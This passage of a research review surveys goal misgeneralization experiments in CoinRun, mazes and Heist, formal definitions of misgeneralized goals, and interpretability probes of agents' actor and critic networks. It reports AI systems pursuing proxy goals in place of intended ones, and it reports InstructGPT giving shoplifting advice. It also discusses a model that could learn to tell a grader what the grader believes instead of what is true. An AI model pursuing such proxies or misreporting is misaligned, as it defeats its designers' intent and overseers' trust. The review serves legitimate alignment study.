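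The same reasoning may explain why a restricted range of positions was enough in CoinRun. An agent that runs right and takes any coin it comes near will find coins anywhere in the level, because it passes through the whole level on its way to the end. But in a maze, the route to the corner may never come near the cheese. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that the amount of random variation matters less than whether following the proxy loses reward in some training levels.

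### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the first maze, the proxy was a direction or a place. The second maze was meant to rule that out and make the agent choose between two visible features. In training, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each in a random position. Excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

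Whether this is an error depends on what the designer intended. It is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but not if it was meant to collect yellow things. The training reward doesn't determine which goal was intended, because it was never defined for red lines or yellow gems. The experiment is best read as a measurement of inductive bias, and it seemed to show that the agent generalizes by colour rather than shape. In the 2021 version, the agent was trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it followed colour there too.

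*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line in about half of them, but the gem in only about 20%. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

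This flaw probably does not account for the whole result. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no colour preference goes to whichever object it can see and otherwise chooses at random. It would reach the gem in about 65% of mazes, well short of 89%. But the flaw still makes the original figure hard to interpret.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, 5 squares by 5, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that remained visible. Training took about 40 minutes per agent instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and run over 10 million test episodes. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference.

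When they replaced the red line with a green one, however, many of the same agents chose the line over the gem, though others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how screens encode colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. If it learned to use green, a red line is almost invisible to it and a green line looks just like its goal. Which grid an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

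They checked this on a plain black background, where agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's preference between those lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how it chose between the red line and the yellow gem. This relationship is fairly strong but leaves room for other factors. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one of the grids, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

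The follow-up casts more doubt on the description of the goal than on the original observation. "It goes for yellow" correctly predicted the agent's choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but it would have been wrong for many agents when the line was green. An observer who had tested only the first pair would have had no reason to suspect this.

Ten seeds also reveal little about rare outcomes. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Several behaved unlike all the rest. Only one of the 512, for example, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If an outcome occurs once in 512 training runs, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including it.

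### Keys and chests

The last environment implements Barnett's proposal, in which keys open chests and only chests earn a reward. Langosco and colleagues built it from a Procgen game called Heist, with twice as many chests as keys in training and the reverse ratio in the test.

Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the reward in this game, because a key earns nothing until the agent reaches a chest. The agent still learned to value keys. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It could still open as many chests, but the detours delayed the reward, which made it count for slightly less.

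Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this because keys were a more frequent signal than chests and were still correlated with reward during training. This agrees with Hubinger's prediction that proxies that help cause the reward would be among the first to appear in experiments.

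The result is less clear-cut than the one Barnett had in mind, because the agent still opened chests. Langosco and colleagues also did not compare its behaviour with that of the two hand-programmed agents Barnett had suggested. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest could be following a fixed order that worked well enough in training, without valuing keys for their own sake.

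The agent's response to the game's key display is evidence against such an orderly plan. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures, while there were still chests to open. This was partly a failure of perception, since the agent mistook an icon for an object in the maze. But it was also pursuing keys instead of chests when it already had keys to open them.

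## 2022: definitions, and what behaviour alone can show

In the first demonstrations, researchers watched an agent get past the monsters but miss the coin, and judged informally that it was pursuing something else. In 2022 two groups tried to define when that judgement is correct. Langosco and colleagues added a probabilistic definition to the published version of their paper, and Shah and colleagues proposed a looser one for any learning system.

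### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires that the agent get a low reward in the new environment and still act in a goal-directed way. Reward is easy to measure. To measure goal-directedness, they used a test from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018).

The test starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and predicting it by treating the system as having goals and asking what would serve them. Physics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. It is much easier to describe a network that plays Go well by saying it is trying to win than by listing its weights.

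Orseau and colleagues turned this into a comparison of probabilities. A device, in their terms, is a fixed rule that links what a system senses to what it does. An agent chooses actions that score well on some reward function. The observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions, and asks how probable it would be for each type of system. Since the observer knows neither the rule nor the reward function, the calculation averages over all the candidates. In Langosco and colleagues' notation, the two averages are

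p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over reward functions and d over devices, and η is the prior weight the observer gives each candidate. Each average is called a "mixture". A policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

An observer can use the same quantities to infer the agent's goal. After seeing τ, the observer gives each reward function R a weight proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). The behavioural objective is therefore a probability distribution over goals, and it need not narrow to one.

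The calculation also needs an assumption about how an agent with a given goal would behave. One option is to train a new agent on each candidate reward and record what it does, but Langosco and colleagues consider this intractable. In their test, they assumed an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, a system that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

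### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where a system can move up, down, left or right. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, weighted equally. The candidate devices responded only to the type of square directly ahead, which could be empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

For this test they scripted four kinds of path rather than training a network. In the first, the system takes the shortest route to a goal that is always in the same place. In the second, the goal has moved, but the system takes the shortest route to the old place. The third imitates a system that has memorised a single route but starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows. In the fourth, the system takes the shortest route to the goal wherever it is.

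| Path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. For the misgeneralizing system the two numbers differ by 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

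p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−15.9)

which is above 0.9999. For the incapable system the difference is 3 in the other direction. The device mixture makes its path about 20 times as probable, which leaves a probability of about 0.05 for "agent". The table's 0.0674 is close enough for rounding to explain the gap.

Neither mixture predicted the incapable system's path better than random guessing. If each of the 50 moves is equally likely to go in any of four directions, the path's negative log-probability is 50 × ln 4, which is also about 69. The path counts as a device because goals explained it slightly worse than reflexes did, not because anyone found the reflex behind it.

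The comparison also does not separate correct behaviour from misgeneralization, because it does not use the intended goal. The same policy produces the first two kinds of path, and the comparison classifies both as the work of an agent, so only the low reward identifies the second as a failure.

The researchers wrote the paths to match their hypotheses, so the test shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the mixtures for the trained CoinRun or maze agents, so the test does not show that those agents are goal-directed. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents does not fit it naturally.

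The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. The gridworld devices could not sense their own position. A device that sensed its position could use a table listing a move toward the old goal for every square, and it would reproduce the misgeneralizing path exactly. Whether the observer still favoured "agent" would depend on how much weight the prior gave to such tables.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition of agency relative. In one theoretical version, their prior weights each device by the length of the program that describes it. An observer can then redescribe any agent as a device by adding at most the length of one interpreter program, so the odds in favour of "agent" cannot pass a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. If the prior also penalises slow programs, everything may instead look like an agent, so they suggest penalising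 agents to compensate.

### Capabilities and consistent goals

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, an observer can view it as achieving that goal well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

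They call their definition of capability provisional, and say that the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. Their definition of goal misgeneralization is broader than Langosco and colleagues' because it covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It is also stricter, because it requires that the model could have pursued the intended goal.

The extra requirement matters for CoinRun if the agent cannot recognise a coin in the middle of a level. Its goal has still misgeneralized under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it gets little reward and heads purposefully for the end. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how quickly it could learn to collect such coins. When Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent for another 100,000 steps, compared with the usual 200 million, it started going back for coins it had passed. This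 suggests that the agent could learn the capability quickly, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

An example without a neural network shows how the definition works. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose them. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, using weights it has learned, and picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both training examples she takes the only non-stop flight on the list. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, which lead to the same choices because the weight on stops decides them. Given a new list, it books an expensive flight at night, which is the worst choice for Alice. The assistant is still capable of the intended goal, since changing its weights would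 correct it.

### Examples beyond CoinRun

Shah and colleagues also give examples from trained networks. In one, an agent collects apples on a grid while monsters chase it. Each apple adds a point and each collision with a monster subtracts one. Shields add no points, but a shield destroys a monster that runs into the agent. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples.

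In this test, the agent created the new conditions itself by removing monsters, without anyone changing the rules or moving an object. The training data also contained enough information to identify the intended goal, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. Its behaviour was a compromise, as it gathered more apples and fewer shields than a pure shield collector would have. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

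In a second gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase, and the world never resets. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more trees remain. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. This case is less convincing because the agent took so long to learn sustainable chopping that it is doubtful whether it had the capability that Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

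The language-model example uses Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. The prompt instructed it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking a user for the unknown values. Each of the prompt's ten worked examples had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

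The "training" consisted of ten examples in a prompt, with no reward. Gopher went on to give the right answer, so the failure was not a lack of arithmetic skill. But the same behaviour can be described without mentioning a goal, as continuing the pattern of the examples, in which a question always comes first.

One example of goal misgeneralization came from an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of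 the map, which is a capability failure.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one received its past rewards as input, so its failure to notice its mistake during the test is harder to attribute to missing information. It could still have failed to use this information, because its partner in training was always reliable and it never needed to learn what a run of penalties meant.

Shah and colleagues are unsure whether their last example is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question, because few of its training questions were harmful. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the model did what its training rewarded. One of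 InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, so it is unclear which kind of answer training rewarded.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens otherwise.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defined the idea more strictly in 2026. It describes an environment as a network of causes and effects, with a utility function that represents the training objective. It treats a change in conditions as a change to the probabilities of some variables. An agent is "robustly capable" over a set of conditions if its policy is optimal in all of them.

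The paper's proof that perfect training behaviour does not guarantee the right goal assumes that the training utility U and another utility Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies in all the training conditions. The paper calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". An agent's goal misgeneralizes if two things are true:

1. In the training conditions, the agent is robustly capable with respect to U.
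2. In the new conditions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal with respect to U.

Ambiguity is a property of the environment and the two goals, so a designer can in principle check for it before training, but only if they have thought of the rival goal. This is an advantage over both 2022 definitions, which apply only once there is an agent to observe.

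The paper's main concern is honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say what is correct" and "say what the engineer would think correct" earn the same reward. They lead to different answers when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The definition is precise, but it assumes an optimal agent, and no agent in the experiments was optimal, even in training. It also excludes cases that the 2022 papers count as goal misgeneralization, because it doesn't cover proxies that were imperfect in training. Keys were one such proxy, and the corner was another when the cheese could be anywhere near it. Two goals that coincide exactly in training make the failure possible in principle, but the experiments suggest that an approximate match is enough.

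### What a trajectory leaves open

All of these definitions infer goals from behaviour, and the same behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. In an open part of the grid, the shortest path to a square is also the start of a shortest path to squares further on in the same direction. An observer who saw only that stretch would have to treat all of those squares as possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that alternative objectives may explain their trained agents' behaviour, but say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes.

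Research on inverse reinforcement learning gives two reasons why it is hard to infer a goal from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues take up this distinction. Some reward functions differ only in scale, such as 10 points for a coin instead of 1, which is harmless because they never lead to different choices. Others lead to the same behaviour in the situations the observer has seen but to different behaviour elsewhere, and more varied tests can separate these. Goal misgeneralization arises from this second kind of ambiguity, but in this case training has failed to separate the goals.

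Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake, and running more tests does not remove this difficulty. If the observer allows for no mistakes, every agent is perfectly competent at some goal, like the bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Once mistakes are allowed, a detour could be either an error or a sign of a preference. The gridworld test avoids this problem by considering only a few hundred simple goals and one simple kind of error, but nobody has a list of the goals a trained network could have learned.

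Alternatively, the agent may merely follow features that accompanied the reward in training. This description is close to saying that the agent has a goal, as Shah and colleagues' appendix shows by applying their definition to image classifiers. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another classifier, which had seen wolves only in pictures with snow, identified wolves by the snow. Shah and colleagues interpret these as misgeneralized goals of detecting rulers and snow. But saying that a classifier has the goal of detecting snow adds little to saying that it relies on snow.

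The same description might fit the CoinRun agent. Its network turns an image into a choice of action, much as a classifier turns an image into a label. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and call both cases competent misgeneralization. They argue that reinforcement learning allows a cleaner distinction between capabilities and goals, because capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function.

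A goal is a useful explanation when a system takes different actions in different circumstances but reaches the same result. By this standard, the maze is better evidence of a goal than CoinRun, because the route to the corner is different in every maze. In CoinRun, the rule "press right, and jump when something is in the way" accounts for most of what the agent does.

Even in the maze, the network may have learned a large collection of visual cues, each of which triggers a suitable turn. Orseau and colleagues discuss a Go network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. They consider it entirely reactive, yet the best short description of it is that it wants to win. A system can therefore both follow features and be goal-directed in the behavioural sense. Under the feature explanation, no goal exists as a separate part of the network, and behaviour alone does not show whether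 that is true.

The two explanations sometimes make different predictions. For Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, the colour grid each one used explained its choices better than a goal of reaching yellow things did. The feature explanation succeeded because it specified how the agent processed its input. Without that detail, the claim that an agent follows some correlated feature is as hard to refute as the claim that it has some goal.

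### Whether these were failures of inner alignment

Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown mesa-optimization. Whether they had demonstrated a failure of inner alignment depends on the definition of "inner alignment", which researchers were using in two ways.

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, reserves the term "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. An agent is "objective robust" if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. For agents that search, inner alignment is one way to achieve this. An agent that does not search can still be objective robust, but the concept of inner alignment does not apply to it. By these definitions the CoinRun agent is a failure of objective robustness, and nobody knows whether it is also a failure of inner alignment. In the comments, Hubinger said that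 a policy made of many heuristics probably would not count as a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics guided something like a planning process.

Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more broadly, as another name for goal misgeneralization, a mismatch between the objective the designers used and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Armstrong and colleagues also call this mismatch an inner alignment problem. The CoinRun agent is a clear example of inner misalignment in this sense.

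The best argument for using "inner misalignment" narrowly is that the term then names a mechanism, internal search. A network that searches should find new ways to achieve its objective in situations unlike any in training, but a set of heuristics may not. If the term covers both, people may cite the CoinRun result as evidence of internal search, even though nobody looked for it.

Nobody has a test for whether a network is an optimizer, and the broad definition doesn't require one. It also fits the harm, which does not depend on search. Researchers who use the narrow definition may prepare only for explicit search and overlook a system that is dangerous without it. A remedy that works for every competent failure also covers those that involve search.

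Hubinger's broader category also has the problems of behavioural definitions. It relies on the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover, and a reviewer of the post objected that it is far from clear what this is. Another commenter expected agents to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, without a clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives.

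A third group thinks the fault lies with the designers' inadequate training data, not with the agent. Training made the agent good at levels with the coin at the end, and the experimenters then changed the levels. In this group's view, "inner" is the wrong word for a problem that better data would have prevented. The experiment with randomly placed coins supports this, since a small change in the data greatly reduced the failure. But it does not explain why the agent learned to go to the end rather than to get the coin, when both goals fitted the original levels.

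All three groups can accept the same description of what happened in CoinRun, so much of their dispute is about which words to use. Langosco and colleagues chose the term "goal misgeneralization" partly to avoid depending on any notion of optimization.

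## 2020 to 2024: what was found inside CoinRun agents

The behavioural tests did not show whether the CoinRun agent recognised a misplaced coin. The first study of a CoinRun network's internals, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), came out before anyone had reported moving the coin. Jacob Hilton and colleagues investigated which objects a skilled agent detected and how those objects affected its outputs, using ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end.

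Their network had five convolutional layers and no memory. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as the 2021 agents, and it failed about one in 200 levels.

### Dividing up the critic's estimate

Most of the 2020 analysis concerns the critic. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the critic in effect estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each remaining step. At a discount of 0.999 per step, an agent certain to succeed would have a value of 95% about 50 steps from the coin and 98% about 20 steps from it.

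Hilton and colleagues used a method called attribution to divide this estimate among the activations in a hidden layer. The simplest way is to multiply each activation by the rate at which the estimate changes with it. But that rate may itself change as the activation grows, so they used a refinement called integrated gradients, which scales the whole layer up from zero and averages the rate along the way. If a is the list of activations in the layer and F is the rest of the network, from that layer to the critic's output, the attribution of activation i is

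aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1. The attributions of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), the whole difference between the critic's estimate and what it would be if the layer were silent. A positive attribution means that the activation raised the estimate.

The researchers applied this to the third convolutional layer, where the features were easiest to understand. A further calculation reduced its 32 channels to a handful of features, most of them close to a single channel. They labelled each feature by looking at the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to buzzsaws, one to enemies moving left, and one to coins. The coin feature usually had positive attribution, so the critic seemed to predict more reward when a coin was detected.

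With hindsight, the 2020 article contains several hints that this feature might not be a plain coin detector. Coins never appeared in the left half of the screen, so nobody knew how the feature would respond to one there. In one frame, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

Hilton and colleagues also noticed that some attributions had the wrong sign, and guessed that correlations in the levels were responsible. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The critic could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods give the right estimate in every training level, but for a coin with no wall beside it, the first adds 1% and the second adds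 3%.

Researchers already had reason to be careful with pictures of this kind. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how people used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a game-playing agent. It found that the explanations people drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to refute. It also tested the maps on Atari games and concluded that they are better for exploring than for explaining.

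### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested some of their labels by editing the network. To remove a feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that activation along the feature's direction in the 32 channels had no effect. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

| Network | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right |
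|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit had the effect expected from the label and little else. Some of the extra collisions with right-moving enemies probably occurred because enemies can turn around. These experiments also provide evidence about the actor, since the actor runs into the buzzsaw. But the network still avoided many more buzzsaws after the edit than when they were invisible, so it had other ways of detecting them.

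The researchers made no such edit for coins. If the agent had still finished its levels after they removed the coin feature, that would have been only weak evidence that it didn't need to see the coin, because the network might have had a second way of detecting coins too.

### The diversity hypothesis

The features in the third layer corresponded to objects, and CoinRun's level generator varies the arrangement of objects. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the "diversity hypothesis", according to which a network usually develops features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level.

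To test it, they trained two networks at each of several training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. The networks trained on 100 levels finished about 63% of unseen levels, and the researchers judged 20% of their features interpretable on average. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%. In one network trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through the level and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many steps were left.

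The ratings were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess which network they were rating, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If it is right, it gives some reason to doubt the coin feature in particular. Coins appeared in only one kind of place during training, so training put no pressure on the network to separate the coin from its surroundings. A feature that detected buzzsaws had to work anywhere, because they appeared in many kinds of places.

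### The same network with the coin moved

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a June post on the forum LessWrong, described the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. (jbkjr is the username of Jack Koch, one of the researchers.) Hilton and colleagues had published their network's weights, so Koch's team ran that network on levels with the coin in a random place. It behaved just like the team's own agents.

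The network therefore ignored coins, even though it had an apparent coin detector and its critic appeared to value them. To find out why, the team repeated the 2020 analysis on the new levels. The coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. They again looked for features and found several whose strongest patches contained coins, but some of these also contained buzzsaws and others coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way.

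They thought another test was clearer, in which they plotted the critic's estimate over one whole run through a level with a moved coin. The estimate may have risen a little when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. One run is weak evidence, and a commenter asked whether they had tried others.

Hilton accepted in the comments that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but raised several problems with the internal analysis. One was that the network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the team's test levels used the Procgen version. The original paints two small squares in the top left corner to show how fast the agent is moving, and the Procgen version lacks them. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels in two ways, and the network's activations might have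 changed even with the coin in its usual place. This does not threaten the behavioural result, because the team's own agents had trained on the Procgen version and also ignored the coin.

Another problem was that the team had used the levels with moved coins both to select the most important directions in the network's activations and to compute their attribution. The old coin direction might still have had some positive attribution in those levels, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the levels with moved coins. The patches could also be misleading because they show only the most extreme examples, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may have a coin in nearly all of its top patches.

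The most useful point in the reply is that attribution could be lost in two ways when the coin is in a strange place. The coin direction might be less active because the layers below it no longer detect the coin, which would mean that the network fails to recognise it. Or the direction might be just as active but the layers above might make less use of it, which would mean that the network recognises the coin but the critic does not value it. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and suggested checking. This would have helped to settle the main ambiguity in the CoinRun result, at least for the critic, but none of the post's five comments is from its authors, and the paper published in 2022 used different tests.

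### A wall the agent could run through

For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from CoinRun. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The critic assigned the most value to the wall at the end of the level.

This is better evidence than the plot of a single run, and it avoids the problems with attribution because it uses the critic's actual output. The paper also includes attribution maps, which show how the critic's estimate changes with each pixel. These highlight the end wall strongly, and sometimes the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. As in 2020, the signs of the attributions were hard to understand, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues therefore relied only on the size of the attributions. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though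 the coin might still matter somewhat.

If the actor had learned the same objective as the critic, it would have headed for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could stop there or keep going. It ran through the wall in all 114 cases. An agent that stopped at the wall 3% of the time would have had about a 3% chance of running through it all 114 times.

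"Go right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the far wall". In the 2021 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agent's proxy was a simple rule about actions, and the new test supports this. The test excludes a goal of being at the wall and staying there, but not a goal of only touching it. In training, the episode ended when the agent got the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn what to do after that. An agent whose goal was only to touch the wall might therefore also carry on after touching it.

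### Why the actor and the critic can differ

One network can contain two different proxies because the actor and the critic need different information. The critic predicts future reward, which in CoinRun depends on how far away the end of the level is, and the wall is a reliable sign that the end is near. The actor can do well without information about distance, because the correct direction is the same throughout the level.

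*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose an action knowing only whether to accept or reject the part in front of it, but it also needs to know about the parts still to come to predict its future reward.

They measured the effect in PPO agents trained on Procgen games by comparing separate actor and critic networks with a single network that served both. When separate, the actor's activations contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. Information about the agent's last action rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. The 2022 agents shared convolutional layers between actor and critic, so these figures do not apply to them directly.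 But each output also had its own later layers, which could extract different information from the shared layers.

The critic still influences the actor during training. After each step, the training algorithm calculates roughly

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and γ is the discount. PPO combines these differences over several steps, and makes an action more probable if the total is positive. For most of a CoinRun level r is zero, so the actor learns largely from changes in the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate rises as the wall gets nearer, moving right looks like a good action even before the agent has collected anything. Langosco and colleagues accordingly describe the actor's objective as a proxy for a proxy. The wall stands in for the coin, and moving right stands in for getting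 to the wall.

The critic is a natural place to look for a goal inside a network, because its output measures how good the agent's situation is. In this case, inferring the actor's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer, even on levels with a moved coin. The positive attribution of the 2020 coin feature was likewise a fact about the critic, and not direct evidence of where the agent would go.

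### An agent that asks for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an agent could avoid the failure by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one CoinRun agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

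The difficulty was deciding when the agent should ask for help. The researchers first had it ask when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when no single action was very probable. This improved its score, but it asked most often at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

They then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to enclose the training data in as small a sphere as possible and treats anything far from the centre as unusual. One version used the raw images and another used activations from the agent's penultimate layer. The activation version did better, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin, and it did only about as well as an agent that asked at random times.

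To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks that only chose between the first agent's action and the expert's. Unlike the earlier methods, these networks trained on levels with randomly placed coins and received the reward. One received the raw images and learned to call the expert only when a coin was on the screen, which it did 11.4% of the time. The other received only the first agent's penultimate activations. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin on the screen and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where knowing how far to jump was useful.

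Trinh and colleagues inferred that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If the activations had encoded the coin's location, the second network could have learned to call the expert at the coin, as the first network did.

The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the coin was either not easy to find in those activations or not worth finding. Many of the coins in the new levels were on ledges, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even for a network that could not detect coins. The network that used this strategy did far better than all the earlier methods and beat the expert playing alone, so it had less to gain from learning to read a faint signal about the coin. A more direct test would train a probe to detect whether a coin is on the screen, using levels where the coin's position is unrelated to the wall or the ledges.

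### Whether the network detects coins

The 2020 study found a coin feature and the 2024 study concluded that the coin was missing, but both could be right because they examined different networks. They also examined different depths. Trinh and colleagues looked only near the end of their network, while in the 2020 network two more convolutional layers and two dense layers come between the coin feature and the outputs. An actor that always goes right doesn't need the coin's position, so the later layers could discard information that was present earlier.

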